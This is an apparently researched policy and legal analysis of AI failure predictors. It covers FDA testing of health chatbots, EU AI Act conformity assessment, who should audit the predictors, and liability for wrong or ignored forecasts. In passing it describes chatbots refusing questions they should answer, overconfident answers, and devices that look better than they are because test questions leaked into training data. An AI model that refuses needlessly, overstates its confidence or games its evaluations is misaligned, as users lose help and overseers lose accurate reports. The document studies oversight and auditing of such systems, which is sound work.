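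Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence it would expect for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes in existing device law.

### False confidence as a safety failure

The FDA is considering a way to test these devices that is loosely based on how doctors earn their credentials. The agency can't test a chatbot on every question, just as nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet, so it would test a range of competencies. Innolitics lists the ten elements of this testing as follows.

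| Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Speed in recognizing danger, and sending too few or too many people for care |
| Scope and boundaries | Manipulation and drift into other topics, with excessive refusal also a failure |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
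| Information gathering | Follow-up questions, and settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Clear language, empathy and the risk of undue reliance |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
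| Agentic competencies | Noticing tool errors, and human checks before irreversible actions |

The element on calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral is the closest of the ten to the proposed requirement. False confidence about contested or outdated information is a safety failure under this element. For example, if guidelines disagree about a drug's maximum dose, a chatbot that confidently gives a pharmacist one figure could fail this part of the test even if some experts accept that figure. A better answer would mention the disagreement or refer the pharmacist to a specialist.

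An overall calibration score could miss this problem. Suppose a chatbot assigns 98% confidence to each of 10,000 answers, and 200 are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 200 of the answers are on contested topics and 80 of those are wrong, its error rate on those topics is 40%, even though its stated confidence is 98%. The FDA would in effect be testing calibration in a named subgroup by singling out contested and outdated information.

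Two other elements limit how far a device can avoid failures by refusing to answer. Sending everyone to an emergency department counts as a failure, and so does refusing questions that the device should answer. They serve much the same purpose as a coverage floor.

The FDA would test the finished device, not the language model alone, so a maker could get credit in the test for adding a separate failure predictor that replaces doubtful answers with a referral. A separate predictor would be useful because language models' own statements of confidence are often unreliable, as the experiments described earlier showed.

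The element still falls short of the full requirement. Innolitics' account of it includes no numerical limit on calibration error and no requirement that a device show a probability of failure for each answer. A device could pass by expressing suitable uncertainty on the test questions and still give users no way to compare the risk of two answers.

Public test questions could also make a device look better calibrated than it is. The FDA warns that the questions may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy or may not represent real patients. It would want independent experts to grade the answers, but another language model could grade them if it met the same standard of independence.

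After these tests, the maker might have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that this wouldn't always mean a new clinical trial. Innolitics describes one option, shadow deployment, in which the device processes real cases but its outputs aren't used in patients' care. This would suit a failure predictor particularly well, because the maker could grade the answers on flagged cases too.

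For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician. It also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The available care also matters when a device declines a case, because declining is much less safe for a patient who can't get care elsewhere.

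### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after

The FDA also asks whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely after release. Wilson Sonsini describes three ways to monitor a device. The maker could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after important changes, have independent clinicians grade samples of real outputs, or watch for changes in patients, data or the model that might reduce performance.

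This would change current practice. The FDA's 2025 draft encourages monitoring plans, but the agency generally doesn't require them for devices it clears as substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Innolitics strongly supports relying less on studies before release and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release covers only one version of a device and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. It adds that monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this change, because its clients could sell their devices sooner.

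Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will follow through. Earlier guidance let the agency authorize some devices while questions about their effectiveness remained, if data collected after release could answer them. But in Lenz's experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do so. Lenz adds some of the monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers.

Whether the trade is safe depends largely on how soon errors are found. Suppose the FDA lets a device onto the market after it handles 300 test cases without a failure, which shows only that its failure rate is below about 1%. The maker must then show that the rate is below 0.1%. The device handles 1,000 cases a week, and clinicians grade a random 100 of them.

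If the true rate is 1%, the clinicians will find about four failures in the first four weeks. A device that met the 0.1% limit would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing that many, so the monitoring would expose the problem. By then, about 40 patients would have received a wrong result. But if it took a year to learn each patient's correct diagnosis, as it might with a slow-growing tumor, the number would be more than 500.

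## Conformity assessment and who would audit the predictors

In a conformity assessment under the European Union's AI Act, either the provider or an outside organization checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. For most AI systems, the EU has no agency like the FDA that must approve a product before it goes on sale. A law requiring failure predictors would need somebody to test them and approve the results, and conformity assessment is the obvious place to do that.

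### From classification to the CE mark

Two invented products, one that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and one that ranks job applicants, show how the process works. The provider first determines whether its product is high-risk. Both probably are, for different reasons, which Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). The X-ray program is a medical device, and the Act's high-risk category includes products that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. Hiring is on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, along with education, law enforcement and public services. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as the hiring program does.

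The provider then writes a technical file. *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, lists its contents, including the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, the accuracy metrics and the reasons for choosing them. The file must also contain dated and signed test reports, the accuracy expected overall and for particular groups, and a plan for monitoring the system after release.

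The third step is the assessment. A provider that does it alone follows Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines the technical file and verifies the design and development process. Otherwise, a notified body examines the file and the quality system. A notified body is an organization, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated for this work.

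Finally, the provider signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act and puts the CE mark on it (Articles 47 and 48, Emerging Technology Observatory copy). For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider must also register the system in a public EU database.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider described the changes in the original file. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices.

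### What providers must disclose about accuracy

Article 15 of the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life and requires the provider to state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the Commission has defined accuracy broadly as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and the Act names neither a metric nor a minimum. They mention a melanoma app that claims 99.8% accuracy, a figure that means little because the disease is so rare.

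*Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people. *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance and stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

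The maker of the X-ray program might meet these duties as follows.

| Duty | Invented entry in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Expected accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Detects 90% of collapsed lungs |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13) | Detects 78% on scans from portable machines |
| Performance for particular groups (Article 13) | Detects 84% in patients over 80 |
| Limits that overseers must understand (Article 14) | Can mistake a fold of skin for the edge of a lung |

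### Whether this amounts to a case-by-case forecast

Suppose a hospital scans an 85-year-old with a portable machine, and the program that reads the scan reports no collapsed lung. The program's instructions give three detection rates that apply to this patient (90%, 78% and 84%) but no way to combine them. None of the three is the chance that this result is wrong. Like a US medical device label, the instructions amount to a published list of weak areas.

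The best textual argument for a stronger duty is Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to override its output. A radiologist can't sensibly make that decision for one scan without some sign that it is riskier than the last. Article 14 also calls for the provider to build oversight measures into the system when technically feasible. Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret "a system's output", which suggests that they should be able to interpret individual results. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If cheap, reliable failure predictors became normal in radiology, a provider without one would find it harder to argue that its oversight measures were adequate.

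On a plain reading, the Act permits a failure predictor as one way of complying but doesn't require one. Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject an output, and a system with an off switch and well-trained staff could satisfy it. The Article 14 duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". None of the three articles mentions a probability of failure for an individual output, and the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires in the instructions are the same for every patient.

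The position changes if a provider chooses to include a predictor. The 2026 amendments define a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety. A predictor that stops the X-ray program from issuing doubtful results has that purpose. If the predictor is itself an AI system, it would arguably be high-risk as well and would need an appropriate level of accuracy. A notified body could then ask how well its forecasts match the outcomes. No court or regulator appears to have considered this reading.

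The amendments also require the original provider of an AI system to pass on "known limitations and failure modes" when another company turns it into a high-risk product, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out that use. The original provider must also give the other company technical access for testing. This would help somebody who wanted to build an assessor for a system they didn't make, although the failure modes are again a list.

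### Who checks, and from when

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the duties and changes some of the procedures, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text. The following scheme combines these changes with the rules in *Article 43*.

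| System | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it has fully applied official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

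Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

If the EU added a failure predictor to the high-risk requirements without changing Article 43, the maker of the hiring program would design the predictor, choose the test cases, grade the results and approve them. The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43 lets it extend notified-body assessment to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

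*Annex VII* gives notified bodies full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. They can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they have to run adequate tests themselves. They can examine the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. This limit matters less for a failure predictor, because an examiner can check its forecasts against outcomes by running the system on new cases. The larger gap is that Annex VII doesn't require a notified body to have any test cases that the provider hasn't seen.

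The 2026 amendments extended notified bodies' periodic audits of quality systems to AI in regulated products, including the X-ray program. These audits can include further tests of the product. Notified bodies that already assess such products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, about six months before the duties begin.

The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for certain outside assessments, including those of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Regulated products in that category are excluded, so the change mainly affects biometric systems. The Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

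### What the technical standards cover

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

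The accuracy standard is at an early stage. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a draft that combined accuracy and robustness as Part 2 of a "trustworthiness framework". By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency. Luxembourg's list of the main standards in progress, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), then had no general part on accuracy or robustness. Accuracy has since become Part 4. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists Part 4's start date as 4 August 2026, which is 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

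The public summary of Part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors but doesn't mention uncertainty or calibration. By contrast, the guideline for providers from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section called "Uncertainty and Accuracy". The European Defence Agency lists "uncertainty calibration" among its measures of reliability, though for military systems, which the Act doesn't cover. Standards writers who want to include calibration therefore have examples to follow.

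A standard probably wouldn't set the pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers, because European standards bodies usually avoid value judgments and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates. The right mark also depends on how the product is used. They argue that a melanoma detector that replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with a lower score. A standard for failure predictors could therefore specify how to measure the residual failure rate and coverage, but a legislator or regulator would have to set the maximum failure rate and minimum coverage for each use.

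In June 2026, CEN members approved the first major standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed it as not harmonised, so following it gave providers no presumption of compliance. Because the standard concerns management, a company could follow it perfectly and still sell a badly calibrated product.

### Five candidate auditors

A provider, a notified body, a government institute, a licensed private auditor or a group of users could check a predictor. The judgments in this table are rough and assume that no law gives the auditor powers beyond those in the AI Act.

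| | Access | Secret test data | Expertise | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Complete | None | Knows the system best | Lowest | None |
| Notified body | Data by right, model as a last resort | Possible but not required | Strong on products, uneven on AI | Provider pays fees | Legally separate, but the provider usually chooses and pays it |
| Government institute | By law or agreement | Yes, for many providers | High but scarce | Taxpayers or a levy | Free of the provider's money, open to political pressure |
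| Licensed private auditor | By contract or license | Yes, if it invests in them | Can specialize | Provider pays fees | Depends on who assigns and pays it |
| User group | Outputs and outcomes only | Fresh real cases | Knows the work, not the software | Spread among members | Good, unless the provider funds it |

Secret test data may be the hardest of these to supply. Suppose an auditor needs 10,000 graded answers to test the pharmacist's chatbot, and a pharmacist takes five minutes to grade each one. With two graders per answer, that is about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A government institute could spread this work across several providers by using the same cases for each. But if the chatbot runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can record every question, so the auditor must either discard the set after one use or run a copy of the system on its own machines.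 Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of medical-device notified bodies, acknowledges that these bodies may need independent, well-documented data sets for additional testing.

How much access auditors should have to the model itself is more contested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss serious problems. For a failure predictor, such access is enough to measure the residual failure rate on a given set of cases. Auditors need much more access to search for unlisted kinds of failure, or to see whether a probe on the model's activations would give better forecasts.

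Independence is easier to assess, because researchers have tested it in another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers instead assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants reduced their pollution.

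An AI provider that needs a notified body under Annex VII can generally choose which one to use, and pays it. This is close to the old arrangement in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. AI audits may attract more scrutiny than those audits did, but the auditor has the same incentive to please its client. The EU could still require providers to pay for the audit but no longer let them choose the auditor.

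Hadfield and Clark proposed a larger role for private auditors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. The government would supervise the private regulators, which would compete to find better methods. But they might compete by being lenient instead, since the companies they regulate are also their customers.

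Failure predictors suit this scheme better than most AI safety measures. The government could set the ceiling and the floor, while the private regulators collect test cases and design the tests. Later, it could compare the failure rates each regulator certified with the rates found in use. A regulator whose certified products repeatedly did worse than promised would lose its license, unless a change in the users' cases explained the difference. Regulators that certify an AI company's "safety culture" are much harder to check in this way.

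An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. A failure predictor could become much less reliable between audits. Suppose the system in the 10,000-case example handles 1,000 cases a week, and just after an audit an update raises its residual failure rate from 1.2% to 3%. By the next audit, it will have produced about 800 additional failures in unflagged cases. An annual audit can check whether the provider's monitoring works, but it can't replace that monitoring.

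*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI developers, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A failure predictor for a trivia service might need only the lowest level, while one used to decide when an agent may move money would justify a level closer to the highest.

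After release, user groups could supply the evidence that other auditors lack. Suppose 40 hospitals use the dose chatbot and each grades 250 randomly chosen answers, of which about 212 are unflagged. A single hospital that found no failures among those 212 could conclude only that the residual rate was below about 1.4%. Together, the hospitals would have about 8,500 unflagged answers, as many as in the original test. The hospitals would have to agree on what counts as a failure and sample at random. User groups can't help before the first release, because they have no outcomes yet.

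The most workable arrangement probably combines several of these. The provider would run the first tests, because it can run them cheaply and needs the results anyway. A public body would set the pass marks and assign a notified body or licensed auditor to run the sealed test. User groups would report outcomes afterwards. Small providers might struggle to pay the fees, so the public body could fund some tests through a levy on larger providers.

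### What an audit file would contain

Whoever does the audit needs a record that another auditor could check. This is an invented file for the dose chatbot.

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of failure | A wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an unhelpful reply; two pharmacists grade each answer and a third settles disagreements |
| Sampling plan | 10,000 questions drawn at random from a supervised trial in 30 pharmacies, plus 2,000 about children, reported separately |
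| Sealed test set | The auditor holds the questions and uses them once; the provider gets only a general description |
| Frozen versions | The chatbot, its standing instructions and tools, and the predictor, each with a digital fingerprint |
| Threshold | Flag any question with a failure forecast of 10% or more and send it to a pharmacist trained in drug information |
| Results by subgroup | Residual failure rate and coverage, with upper and lower bounds, for children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease |
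| Log | Time, version, forecast and action for every question; the outcome for a random sample |

As in the tests described earlier, the definition of failure, the sampling plan and the threshold must be final before anyone opens the test set. Before then, the auditor also records the pass marks and every earlier attempt to pass.

The digital fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly gives a different code. If the provider hands over the codes before the test, the auditor can later confirm that the product on sale is the one that passed. To protect the log in the same way, the provider sends the auditor a code each night for that day's forecasts, so it can't change a 1% forecast to 40% undetected after learning that the answer was wrong. The code doesn't show whether the provider left some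 questions out, so the auditor should compare the number of entries with the pharmacies' own records.

Much of this file would fit into the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems already have to write. Annex IV requires versions, metrics, signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups and a monitoring plan, but not a test set that the provider has never seen, a threshold for flagging cases or a record of individual forecasts. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but Article 19 sets the minimum retention period at only six months. If the forecast concerned a slow-growing tumor, the log could be deleted before anyone knew whether the forecast was right.

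A complete log also contains sensitive information. Questions about doses may reveal a patient's illness, and the provider will want to keep its failures from competitors. The auditor could publish the totals and the results by subgroup but keep individual entries confidential.

### Would auditors only certify paperwork?

Much of conformity assessment consists of reading documents, which critics can point to as a weakness. Under Annex VI, the provider examines its own documentation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the high-risk requirements into questions such as "Has technical documentation been drawn up?" A provider could answer yes even if its product were poor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that compliance may come to mean superficial performance tests, with little attention to the harm a model could do.

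Conformity assessment failed badly with breast implants from the French company PIP. The company filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the material it had declared, although a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. In 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or check the maker's business records. They had to act only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since introduced unannounced audits for medical devices.

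A failure predictor offers some protection against this because an auditor can score its forecasts against outcomes, which isn't possible with a statement that a company has "appropriate risk management". Suppose the dose chatbot's predictor gives unflagged questions an average failure forecast of 1.2%. If the forecasts are accurate, an auditor who grades the answers to 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, should find about 12 failures. If the auditor finds 30, the forecasts are almost certainly too low, since chance would produce 30 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples. The auditor doesn't need to judge the provider's procedures or understand the model for this, and a second auditor could confirm the result with another sample.

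But a lenient auditor could produce excellent scores for a bad system by accepting a narrow definition of failure or excusing doubtful answers. Repeating some of the grading, as in Gujarat, would catch careless or dishonest graders, but not a definition that was too narrow. The law would also have to require auditors to collect outcomes, because under Annex VII they only "may" carry out additional tests during periodic audits.

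Scoring also works much better for the chatbot or the X-ray program than for the hiring program, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The employer could have several experienced managers judge a sample of rejected applications, but that would measure agreement with managers, who may share the program's biases. An audit of the hiring program would therefore still depend heavily on documents and judgment, and Article 43 doesn't require the provider to use an outside auditor.

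## Who is liable when a forecast is wrong or ignored

Suppose a pharmacist asks the dose chatbot about a child's medicine, it gives a dose ten times too high, and the overdose injures the child. The family could sue the company that provides the chatbot, the pharmacy chain that deploys it or the pharmacist. Their chances of winning depend partly on whether the failure predictor flagged the answer. In the 10,000-case example, the predictor flagged 400 of the 500 failures and missed 100, while without a predictor all 500 would have gone unflagged.

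No court appears to have ruled on a failure forecast. The legal doctrines are mostly settled for drugs, cars and machinery, but applying them to forecasts, as this table does throughout, is inference.

| | Provider | Deployer | Professional user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user heeded a warning | Exposed if a safer design was practical | Exposed if it arranged no proper fallback | Usually safe |
| The user ignored a warning | Has a good defense, but not a complete one | Answers for its employees, and for poor training | Most exposed |
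| No warning came | Exposed, especially in the EU | Exposed if it overlooked earlier failures | Usually safe if relying on the answer was reasonable |
| The system had no predictor | Exposed if one was feasible and would have helped | Exposed if it knew of the weakness | Judged by ordinary professional care |

Two branches of law apply. One is negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand wrote this test as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. This is the same as the earlier rule for reviewing a case, p × C > R, with different letters. Courts usually have to guess P, and a failure forecast would give them a figure for the individual case.

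Product liability depends on the product rather than its maker's conduct. Many US state courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by legal scholars. Under it, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn if better instructions would have reduced such a risk. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in the United States.

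### The revised EU directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and its manufacturer must pay for harm from a defect whether or not anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

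The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not other financial losses, so an applicant whom the hiring program wrongly rejected could not claim lost wages. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, its instructions and its ability to keep learning after release. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, they also consider any failure to do so. This seems to apply to a failure predictor too.

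Injured people rarely have the evidence to prove that software was defective, so the directive makes proof easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

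A law requiring failure predictors would affect lawsuits as well as market approval. Anyone injured by a high-risk system sold without a predictor could cite the breach, and the company would then have to prove that the system was not defective.

Chatbots raise a further difficulty, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The dose chatbot is software, but the harm comes from what it tells the pharmacist, so it is unclear whether the rule for software or the rule for information would apply.

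Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Four days before that deadline, it was hard to establish how many had done so. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, the family would have to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

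The directive covers manufacturers and some others in the supply chain, such as importers. The pharmacy chain would count as a manufacturer only if it sold the chatbot under its own name or substantially modified it, perhaps by raising the flagging threshold without the provider's agreement. Otherwise, claims against the chain or the pharmacist depend on each country's negligence law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gap this left, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were split over reviving the rules.

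### When the user heeded the warning

Suppose the chatbot shows a 30% chance that its answer is wrong. The pharmacist checks an outdated reference book instead, and the child still gets the wrong dose. A failure-to-warn claim against the provider would be weak because the provider did warn. The family would also have trouble showing that the chatbot's error caused the harm, since the pharmacist discarded its answer.

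The provider's position is weaker if the pharmacist rechecked the answer as the warning advised but missed the mistake. In both legal systems, a warning does not excuse an unsafe design. If a cheap guard would cover a saw blade, the maker can't leave it off and attach a label instead. The *Restatement* requires the safer design where it is reasonable, and according to the introduction to the EU directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This suggests that if a chatbot is often wrong about children's doses and its maker could easily have checked its answers against a dose database, it could be defective even if it flags every mistake. If no safer design was practical, an accurate warning would count strongly in the provider's favor.

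The pharmacy chain has to make sure that pharmacists can act effectively on a warning. If flagged questions go to a drug-information specialist who isn't on duty at night, the chain may be negligent even though the predictor worked. The pharmacist would be judged on how carefully they followed up the warning.

### When the user ignored the warning

In US medicine, the learned intermediary rule lets the maker of a prescription drug or device warn the doctor instead of the patient, because the doctor is expected to weigh the risk and explain it. If the X-ray program showed a radiologist that a result had a 27% chance of being wrong, its maker could probably argue that it owed the patient no separate warning. But the rule only covers warnings, so a patient could still sue over the program's design. The rule would also give the chatbot's maker little protection if patients used the chatbot themselves.

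Juries in most US states can divide responsibility between several parties. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the pharmacist and 40% on the provider, each might pay that share, although some states let the victim collect the full amount from either. The pharmacy chain would normally have to pay for its employee's negligence.

The EU directive protects the patient more. A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim, so the child's family could recover full compensation from the provider. The provider could then seek a contribution from the pharmacist or the chain under national law. A court can reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone for whom they are responsible, was also at fault. A patient who asked the chatbot directly and ignored its warning might therefore receive less.

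A provider can't assume that a warning will work if it knows that people ignore it. In the 10,000-case example, 73% of the flags are false alarms. If the provider's records show that pharmacists dismiss nearly all the flags within seconds, a court could well find that the dismissals were foreseeable and that the provider should have changed the design.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overriding an AI is legally risky for a professional. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had about 1,300 US adults judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 50% sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% did when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%.

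Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A radiologist who ignored a correct flag would therefore want the jury to hear how many flags are false. The participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The study is also only indirect evidence about failure forecasts, because the AI was looking for disease rather than predicting its own errors.

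An earlier experiment gives professionals a reason to accept an AI's advice when it matches normal practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who received an AI's recommendation on a drug dose. If the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it.

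### When the system failed without a warning

A single wrong answer can't show that a 1% forecast was mistaken, so the family would need results from a group of similar questions. In the children's version of the example, 40 of 500 unflagged cases failed, compared with about six expected from forecasts of 1.2%. If the provider had those results before the accident, a negligence claim would be strong.

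Under the EU directive, the family would not have to prove negligence, but the provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control, regardless of what the company knew. Member states may disallow this defense.

The closest precedent is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to tell which bags did. The judge, applying the 1985 directive, rejected the defense because the general risk was already known. By analogy, a chatbot provider could not escape liability by showing that a particular wrong answer was unpredictable, since everybody knows that chatbots make mistakes. Later English judges have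 questioned parts of the ruling, and a court might decide that people don't expect a chatbot to be as safe as donated blood.

The pharmacist could usually defend relying on an unflagged answer that looked plausible. A tenfold overdose for a small child may not look plausible, and a professional is expected to notice one even if the predictor doesn't flag it. The pharmacy chain would struggle to defend itself if it had kept using the chatbot after several branches reported similar errors.

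### When there was no predictor

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable after the tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather reports that would have kept a prudent captain in port. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI provider therefore could not safely argue in its defense that its competitors don't supply failure predictors either.

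With the invented costs used earlier, a predictor reduces the total cost per 10,000 cases from 500,000 to 330,000, even when reviewers catch only half of the flagged failures. Under Hand's formula, leaving out the predictor would be hard to justify if adding it cost much less than the 170,000 saved.

Causation is harder to prove. A US claimant normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The predictor in the example flags 80% of failures. If reviewers catch half of those, together they prevent only 40% of failures, and the family would lose if it had no other evidence. Some states, however, compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

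An expert may be able to provide better evidence by building the missing predictor after the accident. The expert would train it on results from before the accident, then give it the pharmacist's question. If the predictor flags the question, the 80% figure no longer matters, but the family still has to show that a reviewer would have caught the mistake. The court would need to check that the expert hadn't tried 20 designs and presented only the one that worked.

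Complying with safety regulations usually doesn't settle a US negligence or design claim, although it helps the defendant. Federal law blocks many state claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but generally not over devices the agency cleared as equivalent to one already on sale. In Europe, the AI Act doesn't appear to mention failure predictors, but that wouldn't prove that a product without one was safe enough either.

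### What the logs would prove

A log of forecasts, like the one in the audit file described earlier, could help any of the parties.

| What the log shows | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The chatbot displayed a 30% warning, and the pharmacist dismissed it in two seconds | The provider |
| The pharmacist received 60 flags that day, and most were false alarms | The pharmacist |
| The chain had switched off warnings to save time | The pharmacist and the provider |
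| The forecast was 9%, just below the provider's threshold of 10% | The patient |
| Forecasts for children had been far too low for months | The patient |

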